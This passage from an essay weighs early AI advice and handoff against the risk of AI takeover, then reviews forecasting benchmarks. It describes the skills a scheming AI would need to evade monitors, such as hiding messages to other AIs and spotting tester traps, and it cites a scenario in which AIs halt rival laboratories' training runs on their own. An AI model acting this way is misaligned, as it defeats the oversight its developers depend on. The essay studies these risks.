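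If Min-H lies above Max-C, AIs between the two are too capable to control but not yet good enough to take over the work. The company could stop at Max-C and try to close the gap, lowering Min-H by training better judgement and raising Max-C by building better safeguards, but it might not finish if its lead is only a few months. Greenblatt and Larsen think such a company would probably reduce the overall risk by accepting some danger of losing control on the way to Min-H, which would leave more time to prepare the handoff. They write that a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan for this situation, but they defend the plan as the best use of very limited time.

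Under the roadmap, the company could also stop making its AIs more capable, let itself be overtaken, and put all its resources into safety work that others might use. Or it could use AIs to develop detailed computer emulations of human minds, which could work at AI speed, although one very tentative estimate is that this would take three to five years even with a massive effort. People who want only advice have the simpler option of staying below Max-C and asking AIs at that level for all the help they can give, even if those AIs would manage the whole enterprise poorly.

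### A model of early handoff

A post on the forum LessWrong turns Greenblatt's argument into a simple model with rough numbers. In the model, a reasonably responsible company has AIs that do well on every task that people can check. The company wants to minimise the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe plus the risk that its own AIs are schemers who defeat its oversight. It chooses how much of its lead to spend on training bigger models, how to divide the rest between testing its AIs and using them, and how closely people check the AIs' work.

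The rival is three months away from a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve AI software so fast that capability rises sharply without new hardware. To be ready in time, the company needs breakthroughs that might normally take 25 to 125 years, so the work has to go 100 to 500 times faster than usual.

AIs with human-level judgement might manage this if nobody delayed them. Under the model's assumptions, they think 50 times as fast as people. Replacing 1,000 researchers with 100,000 AIs speeds up the work by another factor of 10 to 20 rather than 100, presumably because research is hard to divide up. Working around the clock adds a factor of three. Together, these make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times as fast, which leaves room for a good deal of waste. But this estimate counts only thinking time. Many experiments need computing power and take time to run, and an AI has to wait for a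 rival's reply however fast it thinks.

The post's guess is that AIs might speed the work up about tenfold if people check everything, even with techniques such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. To check conceptual work properly, people have to follow the research, learn its methods and build new intuitions, which is roughly as hard as doing the work. Three months at that speed would give two and a half years of progress, which is a tenth of the work needed on the lower estimate and a fiftieth on the higher.

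The model therefore implies that the company should hand off the work to AIs, and do so early. AIs that nobody checks could easily take over if they were schemers, so the company should train weaker models, which are less likely to scheme, and use the time it saves to test them and put them to work. If it waits too long, its AIs can no longer finish the work, so it trains bigger ones, which leaves even less time.

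This argument depends mostly on the required speed-up of 100 to 500 times, which is only an assumption. The post's author acknowledges this and says that if the true figure were ten, overseen AIs might be enough. The argument also treats the deadline as fixed, although good advice might extend it. If an AI adviser helped the company negotiate a year's delay with its rival, the company would have fifteen months instead of three, and the necessary speed-up would fall to between 20 and 100. On the lower estimate, overseen AIs would then do half of the work instead of a tenth. Greenblatt expects AIs to gain time, for example by striking deals with foreign competitors and arguing for new policies. This is partly why he thinks AIs that start out in good shape might have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead.

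The post then adds a one-off boost to conceptual ability, perhaps from outside researchers who publish new benchmarks and training tasks. If the company changes nothing else, its AIs deal better with the rival. If it instead stops at a smaller model with the same judgement as before, its AIs are worse at scheming and it has more time to test them.

The second benefit disappears if the company trains until a fixed date, such as a planned launch. The model then ends up the same size it would have been without the boost, but with better judgement and somewhat greater ability to scheme, so the risk of losing control goes up. This is a serious objection to publishing the boost, because whoever publishes it can't make companies stop sooner. The rival might also use the boost and shorten the lead the company is relying on.

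### How much of the boost goes to scheming

Greenblatt's case works only if better judgement helps with safety work more than it helps with scheming. In the example with invented numbers, special training lowered Min-H from 120 to 108, while Max-C was 110. But better judgement might also make AIs harder to contain, which would lower Max-C. If Max-C falls by one point, to 109, the company can still hand off to AIs that it controls. If it falls by twelve points, to 98, the training has not narrowed the original ten-point gap between the two levels.

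The argument for a small fall is that scheming takes special skills. A schemer has to reason without leaving readable traces, control its visible reasoning, and perhaps hide messages to other AIs in innocent-looking output. It must also tell a real opportunity from a trap set by testers. Better strategic judgement gives an AI few of these skills. An AI could devise an excellent plan for deceiving its developers and still fail because it had to work the plan out in writing that a monitor read in full.

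One person who commented on the model argued for improving AIs' conceptual ability soon, while they still do much of their thinking in readable text and are bad at evading detection. The same boost would be more dangerous in a later AI that no longer needed to write anything down. The argument is sensible, but the size of the effect is a guess. The post gives reasons to expect only partial transfer but doesn't measure it, and even a partial transfer could be large.

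Better judgement could also affect whether an AI wants to scheme, as well as whether it is able to. Suppose training has left a model with a mild preference for keeping its options open. If the model seldom reflects, it may never work out where this preference leads, but a better reasoner may ask what it really wants and notice that its overseers stand in the way. Another commenter described two kinds of AI of which this might be true: one whose goals look fine until it pursues them very hard, and one whose goals conflict with people's but which is too incoherent or short-sighted to have realised it. In both, the commenter argued, the tendency to scheme grows roughly in proportion to conceptual reasoning, so developers should want as little conceptual reasoning as possible at any given level of capability.

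If many AIs are like this, Greenblatt's advice is backwards, at least for developers who don't need AI judgement. But keeping AIs unreflective is unlikely to avoid the problem for good, since more capable models will probably reflect anyway. Greenblatt wants AIs that would still endorse their aims after long reflection and with a good understanding of their situation. If a model is going to discover that it disagrees with its developers, it is better for this to happen while the model is weak, closely watched, and still thinking in text that people can read. The objection is therefore a strong reason to train judgement under effective safeguards, but a weaker reason not to train it at all.

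It is also not certain that smaller models scheme less. Some scheming may come from badly designed training tasks and careless grading. A larger model that needs fewer examples to learn could be trained on a small set of excellent tasks, with people grading each attempt closely. If the quality of tasks and grading affected scheming more than model size did, there would be much less reason to stop early.

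People who want to seize power would also benefit from better AI judgement. A chief executive who is planning a coup needs forecasts, threat assessments and strategy, and he can ask his AI for them openly. The AI doesn't have to hide its reasoning from him, so it doesn't need the special skills that make scheming hard. Strong safeguards don't help much, because he may be able to change them. Better judgement would therefore probably help him more than it would help a scheming AI.

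### If AIs only ever advise

The model has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants advice from AIs but no handoff. Its author suggests, as an example of how one might formalise it, that the conceptual help people get from AIs is the smaller of two quantities:

**help = min(the AIs' conceptual ability, the amount of help that oversight allows)**

If people insist on reading and checking everything, the second quantity is probably the smaller one. Better judgement then gives them no more help, but any part of it that transfers to scheming still adds to the risk. On these assumptions, developers who never intend to hand off shouldn't train judgement early.

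For research, this is hard to dispute. A company that needs decades of work in three months can't read it all, however good it is. Strategic advice involves much less reading. Suppose a laboratory's leaders face twenty major decisions in those three months and get a two-page memo on each. If ordinary AI advice leads them to choose well ten times and better advice fourteen times, the better advice produces four more good decisions without adding any reading. (Again, the numbers are invented.) The AIs can also do most of their thinking without people having to read it. A thousand copies could draft and criticise plans for a week and then hand over two pages.

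The leaders can quickly read two pages that condense a week's work by a thousand AIs, but checking them would take far longer. If they can't tell whether the reasoning is sound, they may ignore it and waste the boost. Or they may follow it because earlier memos turned out well, which moves them towards what *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes as handing off trust without handing off decisions. They still approve every decision, but their safety comes to depend on the AIs' honesty.

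Greenblatt says in a footnote that a partial handoff, in which people take advice on the ultimate strategic decisions but still make them, might be better than a full one. But it isn't clear to him that a partial handoff would work with AIs that were noticeably less aligned or had noticeably worse judgement. He is discussing AIs that already do the rest of the work unchecked. An adviser with no other powers can do less damage, as long as people sometimes reject its advice.

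Partial transfer also gives less protection against a bad adviser than against an AI that is trying to escape. Escaping requires defeating monitors and computer security, while misleading readers requires understanding them and their situation, the abilities that the boost improves. A bad adviser would still have to plan the deception without leaving traces, so its weakness at opaque reasoning still helps the people watching it. That is a good reason for readers to keep checking an adviser's reasoning as well as its conclusions, even though this takes more of their scarce reading time.

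However, the boost could extend beyond one laboratory. One commenter on the model said that if anyone who asked an AI heard that the world should slow down and coordinate, that alone would help a lot. Officials, journalists and voters would each read their own answers, so the boost would no longer be limited by how fast one company's staff could read.

An adviser also needs somewhat different judgement from an AI that makes the decisions itself. Greenblatt and Larsen want AIs that make good strategic choices even when they can't explain to people the knowledge and intuitions behind those choices. Such judgement would be valuable after a handoff, but it is of little use to readers who insist on checking the advice they get. Developers who want advisers would do better to train AIs to find the few considerations on which a decision depends and to state them so that a busy reader can test them.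 This would improve the advice and let people use more of it.

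## The view that there is no usable window

Greenblatt and Larsen expect AIs to become capable of the hardest safety work while safeguards can still contain them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagree. They argue that an AI able to change the outcome must reason in ways people can't follow, and that any AI that reasons this way can already kill them. In their view, people can use weaker AIs safely enough, but no help from a weak AI would stop somebody else from building a strong one. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have mostly made this argument about alignment research and huge feats of engineering, and it is harder to make about advice.

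### Coinciding and reversed thresholds

There may be no usable window because AI becomes able to give useful strategic advice at the same point that it becomes capable of taking over. This is the "no sweet spot view" that Carlsmith describes. AI could also become capable of taking over first, a possibility for which he credits Owen Cotton-Barratt.

AI would become able to give useful strategic advice and to take over at the same point if both tasks needed the same ability. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, supports this idea. It argues that the same machinery that makes a superintelligence work could make it dangerous, so behaviour that looks like power-seeking in one setting would pass for "good hustle" in another. For example, an AI that could steer a minister's treaty through a hostile parliament could also outmanoeuvre the minister.

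An AI that is good with software and bad at politics could become capable of taking over before it can give useful strategic advice. Yudkowsky lists several kinds of AI dangerous enough that a first failure would be fatal, and one of them only needs to be able to break into computers and build something smarter than itself on them.

If useful advice and takeover require the same ability, training AIs' judgement early would gain little, but even slightly better safeguards would open a window between the two. If AIs become capable of takeover first because they are good at hacking, developers could hold back that skill or improve computer security. They might have to do a lot of this, though, before useful advice came first.

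Carlsmith also describes two less extreme worries. AI might pass through the sweet spot too fast for it to matter, or people might fail to get useful work out of AIs that could do it. *The Problem* gives a reason to worry about speed. In the game of Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks weak AIs can't help enough

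In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave the best-known argument that AI can't give useful strategic advice before it is capable of taking over. The essay lists many reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is an edited copy.

Yudkowsky starts by supposing that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A laboratory that builds a weak AI and uses it carefully therefore hasn't solved the problem. A sponge is also very safe, he says, but building one won't stop Facebook's AI researchers, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.

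Yudkowsky therefore concludes that someone has to use AI for a pivotal act, the single drastic action that Christiano thinks unnecessary. He offers burning all GPUs as a "mild overestimate" of how much power the real act would take, not as a proposal. He argues that no weak AI could perform such an act. If ordinary ability were enough, people could do it today without AI. They can't, because other people of about the same ability don't want to be stopped. They therefore need an AI that finds a plan they were not even close to finding.

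Yudkowsky argues that people could not safely use an AI's plan to save the world, because no AI output is both powerful enough to do that and simple enough for people to check first. If the plan depends on facts about the world that only the AI knows, people can't work out everything it would do. They could foresee all its effects only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. He also doubts that developers could limit an AI's abilities to good purposes. An AI that can design machines to destroy every GPU can also design machines to destroy people, just as any algorithm that can drive a red car can drive a blue one.

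He considers something close to strategic advice, which is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. He writes that this would be "cool" but would not prevent Facebook from destroying the world, or some open-source group from doing so a year later if someone managed to stop Facebook.

The argument is persuasive about engineering. If nobody knows how to build a machine, an AI that designs it must know something that people don't. But Yudkowsky also infers that if people can't prevent dangerous AI now, they must lack a plan too clever for them to think of. This doesn't follow. Two countries may know how to end an arms race but continue it because neither trusts the other to stop.

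### The book and MIRI's present position

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, criticises the laboratories' plan to have AIs solve alignment. They think a solution requires understanding far more about intelligence and how to craft it, and that human scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. In their view, an AI that could succeed would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive".

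They also doubt that people would recognise a correct solution. A developer who spots a flaw in the AI's plan can keep asking for new plans until he can't find a flaw, but the last plan may just be too complicated for him to judge. In the book they say that an AI of merely human ability could not solve alignment either, and that an honest one would tell its developers so.

In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares said that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once such an attempt would succeed, he said, people would get no second chance to learn from the mistake. He therefore placed current systems below the takeover threshold, even after several of them had escaped from test environments and attacked real computers.

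MIRI wants governments to stop AI development before it reaches that point. In 2023 it made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI one of its main objectives, and it has become more pessimistic about technical research succeeding in time. Its researchers have since drafted an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping dangerous AI research through legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. Soares wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring.

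According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares would halt the training of general-purpose AI and let people develop narrower systems, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. A good strategic adviser is not narrow, because it has to know about people, politics and technology. His proposal would therefore prevent developers from training better advisers, though it would not by itself stop anyone from consulting existing models.

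Carlsmith wants AIs to use the time that a pause gains. He reports that MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, wanted to use it to enhance human intelligence instead, at least as of early 2024. By his account, they did not think humanity should attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and wanted to leave the problem to the smarter people that enhancement would produce.

### The charge that the order is wrong

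*The Compendium*, a 2024 document by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues on the extinction risks of AI, makes a more general objection to "iterative alignment", the plan to have each generation of AIs help align the next. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, it says the plan has an "ordering error", because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". It argues that the plan never includes the work and money alignment requires, and that its supporters at some point assume the problem has been solved, without anyone having explained how unaligned AIs would solve it. Leahy and colleagues expect living with powerful AI to require Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, so they are suspicious of a plan that seems to need neither.

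The charge is right if an AI can be safe only by being aligned. But an AI may also be safe because it has no way to do catastrophic harm, which is Soares's own explanation of why today's systems are safe. Laboratories already get useful work from models whose alignment nobody can guarantee. The charge therefore applies only to AIs that are past the takeover threshold, and it gives no separate reason to think that the window is empty. (Whether an unaligned AI can be used *effectively* is a different matter, since it might be harmless and still give bad advice.)

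It also matters what people ask the AI to do. Under iterative alignment, each generation can pass its faults on to the next. If the first AI is aligned and alignment survives each step with a probability of 95%, it survives ten steps only about 60% of the time. If an AI instead advises a laboratory not to train a successor and the laboratory agrees, no successor inherits its faults.

The LessWrong post *Agents don't have to be aligned to help us* describes a scenario in which early models are benevolent but weak, and their successors gradually become less so. These successors can tell where the trend leads, and they know from their training data that not building unaligned superintelligence is one way to protect people. Almost every laboratory then receives apocalyptic warnings from its own models.

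In the same scenario, some of the AIs also try to halt training, including at competing laboratories. An AI that shuts down a rival's training run, rather than only warning people, takes the decision away from them. Even if the AI were right about the danger, the laboratory would have good reason to treat this as a loss of control. The scenario is therefore better evidence that imperfect AIs could give a useful warning than that people could safely let those AIs act on it.

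### Chief executives, generals and presidents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that people who worry about a takeover should watch for one milestone, an AI agent that is better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action. Such an agent would not have to be good at everything. It might be unable to solve a Rubik's Cube with its own robotic hands, but it could pay or persuade someone else to do it. If this is the ability that matters, Greenblatt's plan to train judgement early looks dangerous, because AI would sooner have a large part of what it needs for a takeover.

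The author especially fears efforts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents. These jobs most obviously need strategic ability that rivals that of the most capable people. A company building an AI general has to create a good strategist deliberately, whereas one building a better AI programmer might do so by accident. The jobs also come with money, soldiers or legal authority, which an AI could use to carry out its plans.

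An AI advising a president would need much of the skill that a takeover requires, since it has to predict how foreign leaders will react and plan years ahead. But it can be useful without being better than the best groups of people. A president already has a capable staff, so a merely competent AI may add little to her decisions, although it could still catch a mistake the staff missed. The same AI might do far more for the head of a small agency without such a staff.

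The adviser formally has no resources of its own, but in practice it has whatever the president uses on its advice. If she reads its memo alongside nine others and often rejects it, the adviser is far from being an AI president. If she has stopped reading the other nine and signs whatever it drafts, it differs from an AI president only in that she could still refuse. The model may be identical in both cases, so an AI with enough skill could reach the milestone just because the president stopped questioning its advice, without further training.

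One commenter on the essay suggested that advisers could also move the milestone further away, because people with AI help would become more capable and an AI would have to be better still to outdo them. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but did not make it a central hope, because AI systems could use most of the same aids, except for improvements to people themselves, such as brain–computer interfaces. Another commenter expected AI strategists to have only a limited advantage at first, since people would use many other AI capabilities against them.

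The milestone still allows for a window. If existential risk begins only once agents reach human level at strategy, as the milestone's author expects, an AI somewhat below that level could advise people without being able to take over. Whether its advice would be useful depends on how good that advice has to be.

### What Christiano and Carlsmith reply

Christiano replies to Yudkowsky that AIs will contribute many modest improvements long before any one AI is decisive. Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that no single weak act would be enough, but to answer Christiano he would also need to show that many weak acts together could not be enough.

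Yudkowsky's reply is that the improvements help everyone. A careful laboratory may use AI to find holes in its safeguards while a careless one uses it to train bigger models, and the careless one can still destroy the world. If safety then depends on defending against the careless laboratory's AI, his claim that a useful AI must be very powerful is fairly convincing. It is less convincing if advice can restrain the careless laboratory, whose leaders don't want to die either.

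Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automated alignment research and doubts that the world can achieve a long global pause. He therefore thinks that anyone who would rely only on restraint, or on human researchers, must meet a high standard of proof. They would be giving up AI labour now, which he calls "the most powerful tool in the toolbox" and admits is also the most dangerous. He might accept giving it up eventually, but only after people had made a very serious attempt to use it well.

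This is a good reason not to dismiss AI help because of an abstract argument, but it doesn't show that there is a usable window. If the first AI able to do the work could also take over, a serious attempt to use it might end in a takeover, leaving no chance to try anything else. Carlsmith's choice is also less stark for advice than for alignment research, because a government that halted the training of more powerful models could still ask existing ones to look for loopholes in the halt. But it would give up the much better help that future models might provide, which is the help Carlsmith cares about most.

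Carlsmith also disputes how dangerous the useful AIs have to be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he replies to the worry that AIs will end up with alien aims. He agrees that this would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals extremely hard. But he wants AIs that follow instructions safely, and he thinks that project can tolerate many more errors. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate capability, which he hopes will help with safety.

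One possible answer, given in *The Problem*, is that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. To succeed, an AI must be able to anticipate obstacles and adapt to them, and it must also be disposed to keep going despite them. If so, nobody can build an AI that is good at long projects without making it persistent.

An AI adviser needs skill at long-range planning but much less persistence in pursuing a goal. It can describe in an afternoon the obstacles a treaty will face over ten years, but diplomats must spend those years working through them. *The Problem* defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome, and writing a memo does not fit that definition. This distinction does not guarantee safety, since someone could put the same model in charge of carrying out its plan. But it weakens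 the claim that good long-range advice must come from an AI that is already pursuing long-range goals.

### Does the advice have to be better than human advice?

The argument that there is no usable window depends on the premise that only advice beyond human ability would change the outcome. If that is true, useful advice must come from reasoning that people can't follow, and Yudkowsky's other steps become hard to reject. But an AI could give advice of ordinary human quality without being able to outthink everyone, if such advice were enough to change the outcome.

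MIRI's own policy work counts against the premise that only a superhuman plan could help. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, designed by people, that they believe would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They say the political will is missing, and MIRI is trying to create it by ordinary means. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) called this an excellent time for readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

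Yudkowsky could reply, much as one of Wei Dai's readers did, that plenty of people already make the case for a halt, and ask why an AI would do better by repeating it. The answer would have to be that people often accept a general point but ignore it when they make a particular decision. The head of a laboratory may agree that AI could be catastrophic and still approve a deployment that relies on a monitor that failed a test last month. An AI that had read every test report could warn her about the failure before she signed, and it would need to know only what her own staff could have told her.

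Advice like this might have a large effect if only a few decisions matter. Soares thinks that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to stop everyone else. Suppose each government has a 30% chance of accepting one, independently of the other, so that the chance of a deal is 9%. If better advice raises each government's chance to 50%, the chance of a deal rises to 25%. If it persuades only one of them, the figure is 15%. (These numbers are only for illustration, and in reality each government would be more willing to agree if it expected the other to do so.)

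Nobody knows whether AI advice would have anything like this effect. AI can also make the arguments for racing harder to ignore, since an executive who wants to train a bigger model can ask it for the best case for doing so and get a good one. Advice would also not be enough if the outcome depended on someone who understood the danger and went ahead anyway.

The premise is plausible for some kinds of help but not for others. Solving alignment or defending against a hostile superintelligence may well require reasoning that people can't follow, but noticing a flaw in a safety plan doesn't. A Lawfare review of the book lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, and much of the useful advice would have to come in that period.

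In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine how developers might respond to a warning from an AI that is still too weak to take over. The young AI, which has not yet thought of deceiving anyone, regularly tells its developers that it will betray them when it matures. The warning is accurate and extremely important, and the AI needs no superhuman insight to give it. But the developers complain that "AI alarmists" have contaminated its training data, and they train it to stop saying such things, which comes close to training it to deceive them.

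## Whether strategic judgement lags technical skill

MIRI expects AI to develop good judgement and the ability to take over at about the same time, while Greenblatt worries that judgement will arrive late unless developers train it on purpose. There is now some evidence about the order in which AI systems learn such things. In an interview for Forethought, Wei Dai discusses whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the best AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

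### How training could produce a lag

Developers train a language model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, including plenty of history, military memoirs and business cases. Developers then have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The second stage works best when scoring is quick, cheap and accurate. For example, a computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests.

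Strategic decisions rarely produce such scores. A laboratory that shares its safety research with a rival may not learn for years whether this led to cooperation, and it won't make many decisions of that kind. Even then, nobody can be sure whether the plan worked or the laboratory was lucky. Developers can train the model on experts' grades instead, but then it learns to write plans that experts like. *Can AI Do Strategy?* adds that competitors react and conditions change, so a lesson from one decision may not hold for the next, and that measures of good strategy tend to become unreliable once people aim at them.

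Suppose a model needs 1,000 scored attempts to improve noticeably at some task. If each attempt takes a minute to test and a developer runs 100 tests at once, the scores arrive in ten minutes. If an expert needs an hour to grade each strategy memo, the same number takes about half a working year. If the developer waits to see how each strategy turns out, it could take a decade. (The numbers are invented.)

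This is a good reason to expect some lag, but it doesn't show how large the lag will be. Models learn something about strategy from the text they read in the first stage of training, and skill may also carry over from tasks that are easy to score. For example, a model that has learned to plan a long software project, notice that the plan is failing and change course has learned skills a strategist needs.

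In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai expected strategy to be easier to train than philosophy because it has a clearer target and builds on simpler strategic skills. Historians may argue about whether a general chose well, but they can usually say what he was trying to achieve and whether he achieved it, while philosophers often disagree about what would count as solving a problem. Developers could start by teaching a model to win a skirmish in a computer game, then a campaign with scarce supplies and unreliable allies, and hope that the skill extends to deciding whether to fight at all.

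It may not extend that far. *Can AI Do Strategy?* divides strategic reasoning into four levels:

1. predicting what will happen if present trends continue;
2. estimating the effect of a familiar action;
3. judging an action that the organisation has never tried, by analogy with other cases;
4. building a new picture of the problem, which makes new actions possible.

Data are plentiful for the lower two levels and scarce for the upper two. At the fourth level, there is often no evidence of whether a strategy is good until somebody tries it. Much of the advice people want about AI risk is at the upper levels, since no laboratory has ever managed AIs that design their own successors.

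Several readers of Dai's proposal thought that strategic skill would improve without special effort. One expected it to "largely track general model capabilities" and wanted people to work instead on validating and auditing AI advice, so that parties who distrust each other could both rely on it. Another thought developers were already improving their models in that direction. But strategic skill can improve with every new model and still lag behind other skills, and the window depends on how far behind it is when AI becomes able to take over.

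### A rough estimate of the lag

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap offers a rule of thumb for a related quantity, the pace of safety work:

**speed-up of safety work = (speed-up of AI research)^0.6**

If AI makes AI research three times as fast, safety work becomes about 1.9 times as fast. If it makes AI research 15 times as fast, safety work becomes about 5.1 times as fast. The table applies the rule to these two speedups and to 5 and 100, the ends of Larsen's range for AIs just capable enough for a handoff.

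| Speed-up of AI research | Speed-up of safety work | AI research outpaces safety work by |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 5× | 2.6× | 1.9× |
| 15× | 5.1× | 3.0× |
| 100× | 15.8× | 6.3× |

Under this rule, safety work speeds up as AI improves but falls further behind AI research. In a year when AIs did AI research that would once have taken 15 years, they would do only about five years' worth of safety work.

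Nobody has measured the exponent, so its value is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. With an exponent of 0.8, a 15-fold speed-up of AI research would make safety work 8.7 times as fast, but with 0.4 it would be only about three times as fast. The rule also doesn't apply directly to strategic advice. Much safety work is writing code and running experiments, which are easy to score, so strategic judgement on its own might lag further. But an adviser's value depends more on the quality of a few recommendations than on how many it can produce, and we can infer little about quality from a rule about speed.

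### Forecasting, where the evidence is best

Forecasting is the part of strategic advice that is easiest to score, and AIs have improved at it very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events.

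In earlier results, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters beat AIs by 0.017 on the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04. The gap was equal to about a year of AI progress, and the institute extrapolated that AIs would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

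AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from Cassi AI, is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure is 14% to 16%, so the case for parity is weaker. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no system had done before under its own name. On a preliminary leaderboard, which requires at least 225 resolved dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

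The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest models, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of each set. It acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and mostly worked alone, although they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but these are fair criticisms of the test.

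Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a more recent comparison in early 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus scored the teams against each other, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the professionals were slightly ahead, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03 on 93 questions.

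Single bots did less well than the team of bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on these 99 questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. An official who wanted a forecast as good as a professional's would therefore have done better to combine several strong bots than to ask one. However, the combined forecast got worse when Metaculus added weaker bots.

The latest result comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, which an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and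 luck can greatly affect the results of a single tournament. But three AIs finishing in the top five is hard to dismiss, and the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A laboratory could therefore afford to ask the AI about every clause of a draft agreement.

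### Judgement or research?

AIs could achieve these results without matching human judgement, because accurate forecasts can also come from other strengths. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement. It argues that AIs make up for this by doing far more research, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on past cases. For one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because people often use it only as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do.

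If he is right, the effect on strategic advice depends on the question. An AI can read every published arms-control treaty before it comments on a new one, and this may well help more than a veteran diplomat's intuition. Research helps less when few relevant cases exist or the crucial facts are in another government's private discussions.

Another possible explanation is that forecasters copy the market price. ForecastBench shows them the current price on market questions, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 and found that none had beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The market questions therefore give little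 evidence that either exercised independent judgement, though this doesn't show that either copied. A laboratory judging whether its monitoring will work against its next model would have no market price to consult.

Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low nineties and the AI at one point fell below 90%. Interest rates are only one subject, but the case illustrates a strategic adviser's need to judge when the prevailing view is wrong.

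How developers improve these systems also bears on the supposed lag. A company can give its AI only the information available on some past date, ask it what happened next, and score the answer immediately instead of waiting for events to unfold. It can then change the instructions and repeat the test as often as it likes. But it has to make sure that the AI doesn't already know the answer, which is difficult. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims of parity with superforecasters because they rested on past questions and many of the studies reported that answers had leaked to the AI.

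AI has advanced further in forecasting than in choosing between courses of action, probably because history records only the results of the choices people made. If a government signed a treaty, developers can score a prediction of what happened next. A strategist also needs to know what would have happened if the government had refused, and there is no record of that.

### The forecasts a decision-maker needs

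A laboratory head considering a six-month delay wants to know how it would change the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four kinds of forecast on which AI is weak or unproven, and she may need all of them.

Conditional forecasts predict what will happen if something else happens. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional forecast was. The experts expected gradual improvement. They still thought AIs were worse than the best superforecasters, but would not guess how AIs compared with an average intelligent person.

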